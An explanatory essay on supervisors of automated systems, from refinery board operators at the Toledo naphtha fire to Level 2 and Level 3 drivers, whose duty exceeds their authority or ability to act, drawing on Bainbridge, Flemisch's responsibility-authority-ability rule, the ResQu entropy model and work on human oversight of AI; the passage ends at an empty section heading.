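# Supervisors of automated systems whose responsibility exceeds their authority or their ability to act, in industrial plants and automated driving

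## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets goals, monitors the process and intervenes when necessary. Control rooms in refineries and power stations have worked this way for decades, and cars with automated driving features now do the same on public roads. The supervisor is usually responsible for the outcome. Problems arise when this responsibility exceeds the supervisor's authority or ability to act, a condition known as a role-responsibility mismatch.

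On 20 September 2022, the board operators of a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, who run its units from control-room screens, dealt with a process upset for almost twelve hours. They received 3,712 alarms, roughly one every twelve seconds, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). One operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was operating on vapour only. The tower overflowed into a drum that normally holds fuel gas. Two workers outside drained the drum as fast as they could on a board operator's radioed instruction, and naphtha ran onto the ground. The vapour ignited and killed both workers. CSB concluded that with fewer alarms to deal with, the operators might have noticed the overflow and stopped the flow.

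Suppose a car on a motorway has been steering, braking and keeping its distance for half an hour. This kind of system allows the driver to look away from the road, and the driver has been reading. A chime sounds and a message to take over appears on the dashboard. SAE International (2016), the engineering body whose standard defines the levels of driving automation, expects such a system to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the signal. In those seconds the driver has to look up, find out what is wrong (perhaps roadworks or a failed sensor) and decide whether to steer or brake.

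Although the driver has one signal and almost no time, where the operator had far too many signals and hours to respond, they are in much the same position. Each was overseeing equipment that did most of the work, must understand the situation before any action will help, and will have to account for what happens next.

### Supervisory control and its five tasks

The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) applies this analogy to machines. Under its strict definition, operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by taking a sensor reading, comparing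 it with a target, moving a valve or a steering rack, and taking the next reading. Its broader definition also covers a computer that only condenses data into displays, or that turns a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback.

The supervisor may be unable to tell these arrangements apart, because in both the supervisor sees and acts through the computer. A control-room operator therefore knows little about the process beyond what the screens show, whereas a driver can also look through the windscreen. Sheridan and Hennessy also pointed out that nobody can follow every event in a system that is complex and partly runs itself. Competent supervision depends on the system's design as much as on the person. Ideally, the system would provide all the information a decision requires and no more, present it clearly, alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention, and indicate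 possible courses of action.

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop behind that report, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a later version of his list, which uses the word "teaching" for giving the computer its instructions.

| Task | In a plant | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide how to switch a unit to a different crude oil, and when to give up and shut it down | Choose a route and judge whether the road and the weather suit the driving feature |
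| Teach | Enter target temperatures, pressures and flows | Set the speed and following distance, then switch the feature on |
| Monitor | Watch levels and temperatures, and correct a target when one drifts | Watch the traffic and the car's position in its lane |
| Intervene | Put a controller in manual, close a valve or shut down the unit | Brake or steer, or take over at the exit where the feature stops working |
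| Learn | Change the start-up plan after an upset | Stop using the feature on a stretch of road where it has performed badly |

The tasks happen on different timescales. Supervisors make small corrections in quick succession while monitoring, take longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and take longer still to apply what they learn to planning. Intervening includes routine handovers at the end of a job as well as emergencies. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published another version of the list, in which diagnosing is a separate task between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because an operator who has noticed an alarm may still not know where the liquid is going.

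Plants differ in which tasks they leave to people. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that in an extreme emergency at a nuclear power station, electronics trigger the main safeguards, such as inserting boron rods and injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, to distinguish several senses of the word "responsible". The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, in the sense that he had a duty to protect them. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the distinction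 to people who work with automated systems, where the person who has the duty and the cause of the outcome can more easily differ than on a ship with a captain at the helm.

*Role responsibility*, or duty, is assigned in advance and covers the tasks and outcomes a person must answer for. A board operator has it even on a night when no valve needs adjusting. *Causal responsibility* is the share of an outcome that the person's own actions determine. If an automatic trip was about to close a valve anyway, an operator who closes it a moment earlier has done their duty but had almost no effect on the outcome. *Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, which a court assigns after the event. A driver might bear it for a collision that the car's automated steering caused. Douer and Meyer observe that the law may hold a person fully responsible even if they contributed very little to the outcome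 or lacked the control to prevent it.

*Authority* is what a person is allowed to do, including taking control from the automation or giving it back. An operator who has to telephone a manager before shutting down a unit lacks the authority to shut it down alone, even with the shutdown button within reach. *Ability* means the information, skill, time and tools needed to perceive, decide and act. A driver who has just looked up from a book is allowed to take the wheel at once, but does not yet know what is in the next lane. *Control* is the influence that a person or machine is exerting on the process now. While a car steers itself, an alert driver has the authority and ability to steer, but the car has control of the steering.

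In a well-designed role, a supervisor is responsible only for what they have both the authority and the ability to do. At the Toledo refinery, operators were given a duty on paper without the means to carry it out. The refinery's hazard studies included human intervention among the safeguards against an overflow into the fuel gas drum, but the CSB found no procedure or written instruction for operators dealing with a high liquid level in that drum.

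### The driving levels

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature and a Level 3 feature at different times. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision.

At Level 2 the feature both steers and controls speed. According to SAE International's public chart (2021), the person in the driver's seat must "constantly supervise" it and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", so the driver may have to notice a problem without an alert from the system.

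According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must drive when the system requests it. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an earlier summary of the levels, defines this "request to intervene", also called a takeover request, as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. At Level 4 the vehicle needs no human fallback within its operating conditions, such as certain roads or weather. If something fails, the system must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by making a controlled stop.

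At Level 2, the system steers and the driver keeps the monitoring task on Sheridan's list. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to monitor but still has to intervene, although a supervisor relied on monitoring to know when and how to do so. The driver still does the planning at both levels because, as Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* explains, the driver decides when to engage the feature.

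The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than in the short definitions. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 revision of the standard allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the vehicle at Level 4. The revision also separated remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle advice or permission but does not steer or brake it.

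### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising automation is hard. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In Bainbridge's account, the designer may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

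Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas beginners make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again, and will discover this while taking over a process that usually has something wrong with it already. Bainbridge therefore argues that the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average.

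Diagnosis depends on knowledge of the process, which people acquire by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They forget what they learn in a classroom if they do not practise it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

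Experiments on vigilance had already cast doubt on whether an operator could simply watch and call for help. Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator cannot check a fast computer's decisions one by one as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even the results can mislead, because an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault until it is too large to correct.

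She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities it requires. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

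Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment, so her paper explains why a mismatch should arise but doesn't measure how large it is. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies she described persist. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, reject the assumption behind the designer's attitude, that people are unreliable components. In their view, systems mostly work because people vary what they do, which makes up for what the designers failed to foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

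Operators do more than the tasks automation leaves to them. Their improvisation can help, but it can also go badly. At Toledo, workers drained the drum to try to make up for a gap in the plant's safeguards, and the draining released the naphtha.

### Plant and road as working settings

How much this matters in a given job depends on conditions Bainbridge listed, including how fast the process changes, how often the automation fails, and how simple and cheap a shutdown is. Refineries and cars differ on most of these conditions.

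Plant supervisors can have far more time to act than drivers do. The trouble at Toledo began with water in the naphtha processes almost 24 hours before the fire, according to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists. A Level 3 driver may get a few seconds to respond to a takeover request. But plants can also fail quickly, and Bainbridge gave the example of the pressurised water reactor, where a failure can develop within seconds and without warning. She thought this case required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She considered manual shutdown workable where the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A driver with only seconds to respond does not have that time, and so is in a position more like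 the reactor operator's than the refinery operator's.

Plant operators usually have more training and support than drivers. A refinery selects and trains its operators, and it can send them to a simulator to practise rare events. Drivers usually have an ordinary licence and whatever they have learned from the manual. An operator also has colleagues at the other control boards, workers outside who can go and look, and someone to take over at the end of the shift. Communication between them can fail. CSB found that the flood of alarms contributed to delays and errors in communication between shifts. The driver of a private car normally has nobody to consult and nobody to take over.

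Plant operators and drivers also have different things to keep track of. A process plant has so many interacting control loops that an operator needs alarms to find the right part of it quickly, though Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse more than help. During a process upset, the operator has to pick out the few signals that matter. A driver has a wheel, two or three pedals and a direct view of the road, but no instrument shows what other road users will do next. A driver who has been reading has to work out from scratch what is happening on the road.

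Supervisors also differ in how easily they can stop the system. Operators can shut down a refinery unit or put it into "hot circulation", a holding mode short of a full shutdown. CSB named the failure to do either as a contributing cause at Toledo, and it recommended guidance on when an abnormal situation has become too difficult to manage and operators should take such a step. Stopping a unit costs money, and somebody has to decide when to do it. A car can stop within seconds at almost no cost, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and reaching the hard shoulder takes more driving. At Level 4, the system does that driving. At Level 3, SAE International expects the driver to bring the car to a minimal risk condition after a takeover request, if the driver judges it necessary.

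## How duty, authority and ability come apart

A refinery operator who gets more alarms than they can handle and a driver who must take over from an automated car while reading a book are both responsible for more than they can do. They fall short for different reasons, and a remedy that helps one may not help the other. Comparing them requires a definition of a role in which responsibility matches authority and ability.

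### A rule for a well-matched role

The human-factors engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues proposed such a rule in 2012, while working on highly automated cars. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Responsibility, authority and ability each cover a portion of the work of controlling the process. Responsibility here means role responsibility. Suppose a board operator could make interventions ranging from trimming a flow to shutting down the unit. Under the rule, the company may hold her answerable for an intervention only if she has permission to make it, and should give her that permission only if she is able to make it properly. Flemisch and colleagues thought it unfair to give people responsibility without authority and ability, and unwise to give them authority without ability.

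The rule allows a person's ability to exceed their authority, but not their responsibility to exceed it. A worker out in the plant may know exactly how to restart a pump and still have to leave it to the control room. This is acceptable unless the worker is also held responsible for the pump.

*Meaningful human control* (2021) extends the rule from vehicles to AI systems in general. In this account, machines can have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility, so whatever a machine is permitted to do must trace back to an engineer, operator, user or manager. Those who exert more control should carry more of the responsibility. The worst breach Flemisch and colleagues described was an automated system that does the whole control task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

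Researchers on information systems make a similar demand. In *Designing controllable accountabilities*, Boos and Grote (2012) used a case study of product authentication to describe how designers can, before a system goes into use, match what people are accountable for with what they can control. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston develop a theory of the same alignment for the developers and users of AI. All of these are principles for designing a role, and they don't establish how often real roles fail to meet them.

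### Permission to control, and permission to change who controls

Flemisch and colleagues distinguished *control authority*, which is permission to carry out a given share of the control, from *change authority*, which is permission to alter how people and machines share it. In their example of two pilots, the one flying the aircraft has control authority, but the captain has change authority and may take over at any time by saying "I take control".

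They applied the distinction to prototype cars in HAVEit, a European research project. The cars had three modes, which differed in how much of the driving the automation did, and the driver could switch between them. The automation could normally only suggest a switch. It could take over in an emergency that called for braking faster than a person can react, or when the driver ignored a series of escalating alarms.

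Even in the emergency, the driver was still allowed to override the car. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that this broke their own rule, because the driver had authority without the ability to use it well. They accepted the breach because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation. The rule can therefore conflict with a designer's other obligations, which sometimes take priority.

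A Level 3 driver may take control from the car at any moment but has little say over when the car hands control back.

### Overload and standby

Two ways of breaking the rule matter especially for supervisors. In the first, *overload*, the supervisor has ample authority but too little ability, because information arrives in a form or at a rate that nobody could interpret. A board operator may have permission to shut down a unit and several hours to do it, but be unable to tell from the screens whether a shutdown is necessary.

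People can have more authority than ability without being in a difficult position. A train passenger may pull the emergency handle with only a vague idea of what is wrong, and nobody blames the passenger for failing to diagnose the brakes. A board operator's position is harder because the operator is also responsible for everything they have authority over. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2018) points out that abnormal situations call for diagnosis and adaptive intervention. Operators also face many alarms at once in these situations.

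In the *standby* pattern, the automation does nearly all the work and the supervisor steps in late. The supervisor's duty exceeds their authority. It also exceeds their ability to act, because they lack time and do not know how the situation arose. For example, someone may be responsible for the safe passage of a driverless vehicle but only be allowed to advise it from an office. Supervising vehicles makes the shortfall in ability worse. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how long stretches of routine monitoring cause attention to drift, and then a rare hazard demands intense mental effort just when the supervisor must intervene quickly.

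In both patterns, supervisors are responsible for more than they are able to do. Authority matters less than it might seem, because a supervisor needs both permission and ability to secure an outcome, and is limited by whichever they have less of.

Suppose, for illustration, that duty, authority and ability could each be scored out of ten, and that the lower of authority and ability limits how much of the duty a person can meet. An overloaded operator with a duty of 8, an authority of 9 and an ability of 5 can meet 5 of the 8, and raising her authority to 10 would not change that. A supervisor on standby with a duty of 8, an authority of 3 and an ability of 4 can meet 3. Raising this supervisor's authority to 8 would increase that only to 4, half of what the role requires. More authority would completely solve the problem only for someone who already had the ability, such as a technician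 with an ability of 9 whose instructions forbid a repair the technician knows is right.

The scale slightly overstates what all of these supervisors can do. A supervisor needs both permission and ability for the same intervention, but may have permission for some interventions and the skill only for others.

Extra authority can leave a supervisor worse off if it brings extra duty. An operator who gains the right to shut down a second unit will probably also have to answer for not shutting it down.

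### The double bind

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. A technician who knows the right repair but is not allowed to make it is in this position. Whatever the technician does, others can fault it in hindsight.

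Woods and colleagues took their main example from Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear power plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures. The managers of this plant went further and required staff to follow every procedure word for word. But the procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted one another, and situations arose that their writers had not foreseen.

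Workers given an inadequate procedure were in the wrong if they departed from it, and also if they followed it, because the job came out badly. Waiting for formal permission to deviate would have slowed the work substantially, and the process for correcting a procedure was cumbersome. Operators, mechanics and technicians could also be fined personally for errors. They coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", as one worker described it, in what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system".

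Woods and colleagues doubted that better procedures could solve this problem. In studies of simulated and real accidents, nuclear operators using written instructions had two kinds of difficulty. Some kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect. If an organisation punishes both kinds of error, its operators risk punishment whether they follow the instructions or adapt them. Instructions that cover every exception are also longer and harder to use on an ordinary day.

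Automated advice can also separate responsibility from authority. Woods and colleagues considered diagnostic programs that ask an operator for data and then return a solution. The program controls how the problem gets solved, but the operator remains responsible for the result, even if the program's output is called "advice". The operator is at fault for rejecting a correct solution, for accepting a wrong one, or for failing to solve the problem unaided after rightly distrusting the program. The aviation researcher Charles Billings concluded that people who are to remain responsible for safety must keep *effective* authority. Woods and colleagues described the research as limited but consistent in finding that systems that split authority from responsibility cope poorly with surprises.

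The word "effective" matters because an operator can have formal permission to stop production but little freedom to use it, for example if they expect a reprimand, a lost bonus or a bad reputation for doing so. The company loses a day's output whether or not the stop was needed, and if the stop prevents an accident, no accident occurs to show that it was needed. Stopping will therefore often look like a mistake afterwards, even when the operator's judgement was good.

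Woods and colleagues found the same pressure on anaesthetists. An anaesthetist who notices a hint of a heart problem may postpone the operation for further tests. The tests cost money, disrupt the day's schedule and annoy the surgeons, and they usually reveal nothing important. But if the operation goes ahead and the patient is harmed, a reviewer can easily conclude that the anaesthetist should have waited. Such pressure may never appear in a written policy. The US Navy, for instance, treated the captain of the *Stark*, a frigate hit by missiles in 1987, very differently from the captain of the *Vincennes*, a cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988. Woods and colleagues think this sent other commanders a clear but unstated message.

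### Testing the rule on five roles

The table applies the rule to five jobs. "Stop-work authority" is a company's permission for any worker to halt a job that looks unsafe.

| Role | Duty | Authority | Ability when trouble comes | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board operator | Keep the unit within safe limits and handle abnormal situations | May change targets, take manual control and, at many plants, shut down the unit | Has training and often time, but may be unable to interpret the alarms | Authority exceeds ability |
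| Plant worker with stop-work authority | Work safely and halt a dangerous job | May stop the job, but usually not run the unit | Sees the job close up, but may not know the state of the wider process | Duty exceeds practical freedom if the company penalises stopping; ability may also fall short |
| Level 2 driver | Watch constantly and correct the car's errors | May override at any time | Attention may have drifted, and an error may come without warning | Authority exceeds ability |
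| Level 3 driver | Resume driving on request | May take over at any time, but has little say over when the car hands back control | Has seconds to work out what is happening | Authority to take over exceeds ability |
| Remote assistant | Give the vehicle sound advice or permission in time | May advise or approve, but not steer or brake | Depends on what the vehicle transmits, and joins the situation late | Duty may exceed authority, and ability is often short too |

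In the table, supervisors in plants do not consistently have more authority than those in cars. A Level 2 driver may brake or steer at any moment without asking anyone, and so has more freedom than a board operator who must telephone a manager before a shutdown. The technicians in Hirschhorn's study worked in a plant and had very little authority over how they did their work.

The Level 2 driver has a small share of control and little opportunity to use their authority. For most of a journey, the car steers and there is nothing to correct. When the car does make an error, the driver may have a second or two in which a correction would help. *Meaningful human control* makes the same point about drivers with final authority over a fully autonomous car, who cannot make full use of it once their awareness or skill has declined. A small share of control is also different from a small influence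 on the outcome, which Douer and Meyer's model measures separately.

Drivers break the rule in the same way as the board operator, because their formal authority exceeds their ability to act. The operator has too much information to interpret, while the driver has too little time and knows too little about the situation. Drivers belong to the standby pattern in practice, because they have permission to act but hardly any chance to do so. Of the five, the remote assistant comes closest to the strict form of that pattern, but only if the assistant's duty extends to the safety of the journey. An assistant who answers only for the quality of the advice has enough authority.

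The driver's position also arose differently from the operator's. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that manufacturers turned drivers into supervisors by putting products on the market, without legal or ethical deliberation about the new role. The law expects these drivers to be constantly vigilant but requires little training and does not clearly define their role.

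### What two other analyses add

Robert Karasek's 1979 demand-control model describes how such jobs affect workers. It explains mental strain in terms of a job's demands and the worker's "decision latitude", meaning the freedom to decide how to work and use one's skills. Strain is highest when demands are high and latitude is low. Karasek called jobs with high demands and high latitude "active", and expected them to encourage learning.

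The nuclear technicians fit the high-strain type well, but the overloaded board operator fits it less well. Judged by demands and formal latitude, an operator who is allowed to shut down a unit has an active job, even when the alarms make no sense. Latitude is closer to authority than to ability, and the model does not separately account for whether a person can understand the information. It also describes a job as a whole, whereas a standby supervisor's work may be dull and undemanding for months, then high-strain for ten seconds. The model predicts the worker's strain, but an operator may feel calm while missing a critical alarm.

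Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, come closer to the question of whether the supervisor can prevent harm. They wrote about people who oversee high-risk AI systems, and proposed that such a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects, for instance with a stop button that works.
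- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which requires being awake, attentive and in a fit state.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests suitable weight.

Causal power includes both authority and the tools that form part of ability. The rest of ability consists of epistemic access and self-control, which are useful to separate because the overloaded operator may have plenty of self-control but lack epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues illustrate failing self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Clearer displays would help the operator but would not make the fleet supervisor's job less dull.

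Time pressure can remove both epistemic access and causal power. A person with a few seconds' warning may not have time to understand the situation, and a person with only a split second to override may not even have time to press the button. A driver can therefore have unlimited permission to take over but be unable to use it.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a disconnected stop button, from options that are real but unattractive. An operator who expects a penalty for stopping production still has a real option, so the penalty affects the operator's intentions but not their causal power. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may accept its output if they think they could not justify the override. Flemisch and colleagues' rule leaves out intentions, so it covers such cases only if authority includes the practical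 freedom to act.

Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible when they meet all of the first three conditions. An operator who could not have understood the alarms would therefore have a duty to prevent the accident but would not be morally responsible for failing to do so. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this definition in law. They also do not say how fully each condition must be met, which is the hard question for anyone approving a particular control room or car.

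### The responsibility vacuum

Both patterns concern one person in one role, but *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a whole organisation in the same condition. The paper discusses software companies in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a human reviewer approves each change before release.

They compare *G*, the number of decisions per hour that need approval, with *H*, the number per hour that a reviewer can properly verify. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can read each change and understand what might go wrong with it. As *G* rises above *H*, the reviewer has less time for each change. Once *G* passes some multiple of *H*, the reviewer no longer has time to understand any change and approves whatever has passed the automated tests. The company's records still show a name beside every approval.

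A responsibility vacuum exists when somebody has approved a decision but nobody in the organisation had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. It is a stricter form of the overload pattern, in which authority remains but ability has gone. An overloaded board operator may have a colleague with the authority and the time to work out what is happening, whereas in a responsibility vacuum no such colleague exists.

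The comparison of rates also applies to a control room. The alarms at Toledo came at about five a minute. If a single operator needed one minute to interpret each alarm, he or she could have interpreted only one in five as they arrived.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that additional automated tests make the problem worse. Each test gives reviewers another green mark to look at but no more time, so they pay more attention to the marks and less to the code. Reviewers who rarely read the code also become less able to understand it, which lowers *H*. In their view, better tools and training can postpone the vacuum, but an organisation can avoid it only by changing who is responsible for what. It can limit the number of decisions, or make someone responsible for batches of changes instead of single ones. It can also let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation, although this gives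 up individual responsibility.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual. They observed no reviewers, their code examples are schematic, and they maintain that their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. Those assumptions do imply that *G* can exceed any fixed *H*. But evidence is needed to show whether a given company has reached that point, and whether understanding collapses at a threshold, as they claim, rather than fading gradually. Researchers on AI in healthcare had already used "responsibility vacuum" for fragmented responsibility that they found in practice, which suggests that the problem is real but doesn't confirm Romanchuk and Bondar's explanation.

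### Duties that rightly exceed present ability

One might object that the rule is too demanding, because some duties seem to exceed a person's present ability without being unfair. A trainee operator has a duty to learn the shutdown procedure because she cannot yet perform it, and a driver who is too tired to supervise a car has a duty not to set off.

The objection rests on confusing two duties in each case. The trainee's duty is to learn, which requires an instructor, practice time and perhaps a simulator. If she has these, her duty does not exceed her ability. Her duty to perform a shutdown should begin only when she can do it, and the company breaks the rule if it puts her in charge of the board before then. So each duty must be compared with the person's ability to fulfil it at the time it applies.

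A duty to refuse works in the same way. The tired driver needs only to recognise the tiredness and stay at home, which is usually, but not always, easier than driving well. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) cites evaluations of commercial driving systems in which drivers often did not understand how well they or the system could react. People who misjudge their own reactions cannot reliably tell when to refuse. An employee must also be free in practice to refuse, and one who expects a penalty for declining a task is back in the double bind. Refusal also has to come early. A driver can decline to switch on a Level 3 feature, but once the takeover request sounds on a motorway, declining to drive is itself dangerous.

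The argument that people rise to what others expect of them only partly justifies a duty that exceeds ability. Sterz and colleagues think that a feeling of accountability may make supervisors more attentive, though it may also make them more stressed. But extra effort helps only where effort was lacking. Trying harder does not give a supervisor more time to respond, or make it clear which of several hundred alarms to believe.

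## Measuring how much a supervisor influences the outcome

A board operator may have a duty to respond to alarms and full authority to close valves, yet make almost no difference to what happens, because anyone else in the job would also have done what the alarm indicated. The operator's influence on the outcome, or causal responsibility, depends on what the operator and the automation do over many shifts, so it has to be measured. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to do this. It expresses the person's share in determining what the person and the machine do together as a number between 0 and 1.

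Douer and Meyer give three reasons why this share can be smaller than the person's duty. The person may lack the authority to take the necessary actions, which is the double bind. The person may have the authority but be unable to use it properly, for example because the automation's workings and displays are hard to understand. Even without these obstacles, chance may leave the person with little influence. A company settles authority in advance, but influence also depends on how often faults occur and how reliable the automation is. For example, an operator may be free to override an alarm system but will seldom have a reason to if the system is nearly always right.

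### Entropy and the formula

The model uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If an operator leaves a valve open on 99 occasions out of 100, an onlooker who always guesses "open" will rarely be wrong, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If the operator never touches the valve, the entropy is 0. For an action *Z* that can turn out in several ways, each with probability *p(z)*, the formula is:

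H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *Y* is known. In the ResQu model, *Z* is the action that the person and machine finally carry out, and *Y* stands for everything the automation contributes, including its measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. The person's share is:

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share depends on how well an onlooker who sees all the automation's output, but not the operator, could predict the actions taken. The share is 0 if the onlooker can predict every action, because the operator has then added nothing, and 1 if the output does not help the onlooker at all. The model includes no other source of unpredictability, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the operator's contribution.

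*Z* is an action, such as closing a valve, not the fire or collision that might follow. The formula does not measure whether the action was right.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant has records of 1,000 occasions on which an operator could have closed a valve. An alarm sounded on 200 of them.

| | Operator acted | Operator did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No alarm | 8 | 792 | 800 |
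| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

The operator acted on 188 of the 1,000 occasions, so the entropy of the action is about 0.70 bits. When the alarm sounded, she acted nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. When it was silent, she acted one time in a hundred, which leaves 0.08 bits. The average, weighted by how often each situation occurred, is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.16 bits. Her share is therefore 0.16/0.70, or about 0.23.

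A colleague who acts on all 200 alarms and never acts without one has a share of 0, because the alarm fully predicts whether he acts.

The operator departed from the alarm on only 28 of the 1,000 occasions, so the share of 0.23 is not the frequency of her departures. These few departures produce such a large share because the action is fairly rare, so there was not much uncertainty about it to explain.

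### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a case in which a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator decides whether to fire. The structure is the same when an alarm classifies readings as faulty or normal and an operator decides whether to shut down. The operator in their model always makes the final decision, so a low share cannot be due to a lack of authority.

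They describe the skill of both the person and the machine by a *detection sensitivity*, written *d′* ("d-prime"). Suppose faulty pumps vibrate more than healthy ones on average, but some healthy pumps vibrate more than some faulty ones. A detector's *d′* is the distance between the two averages as the detector perceives them, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell the pumps apart. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a detector with a *d′* of 1 classifies 69% of the faulty pumps and 69% of the healthy ones correctly, and a detector with a *d′* of 2.3 classifies 87% of each correctly.

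According to Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person's share falls below 20% if the automation's *d′* is more than twice the person's, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times the person's. If the automation's *d′* is less than a third of the person's, the person determines almost all of the outcome. When the two are equally good, the person's share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor alarm gives a poor operator little reason to change her mind.

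These results assume that the person is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the automation is, and agrees with its designers about the costs of different errors. They also assume that the person and the machine observe separate, uncorrelated features of the situation. This last assumption gives control-room operators more independent information than they have, since they mostly see the process through the plant's own instruments. An operator with no independent information can only go along with the machine. Douer and Meyer give the example of someone in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a weapon whenever a light comes on, and so approves every shot without contributing to the decision.

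The calculated share was the same whether the automation needed the operator's approval or went ahead unless the operator vetoed it, because a rational operator with the same information would make the same decision in both cases. This holds only if the operator has time to decide. Otherwise, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead.

The person's share increases when she and the system's designers disagree about the costs of errors. Suppose the designers are so worried about missed faults that they make the alarm sound at the slightest sign of one. It will then also sound for many healthy pumps. An operator who thinks needless shutdowns are costly cannot simply follow such an alarm and has to rely more on her own observations, even if the sensor is more accurate than she is. In Douer and Meyer's calculations for automation with three times the person's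 *d′*, the share rose from under 10% to 40–50% when the two decision thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. The operator's skill is the same, but she has more influence because the alarm is less useful to her.

### What people did in the laboratory

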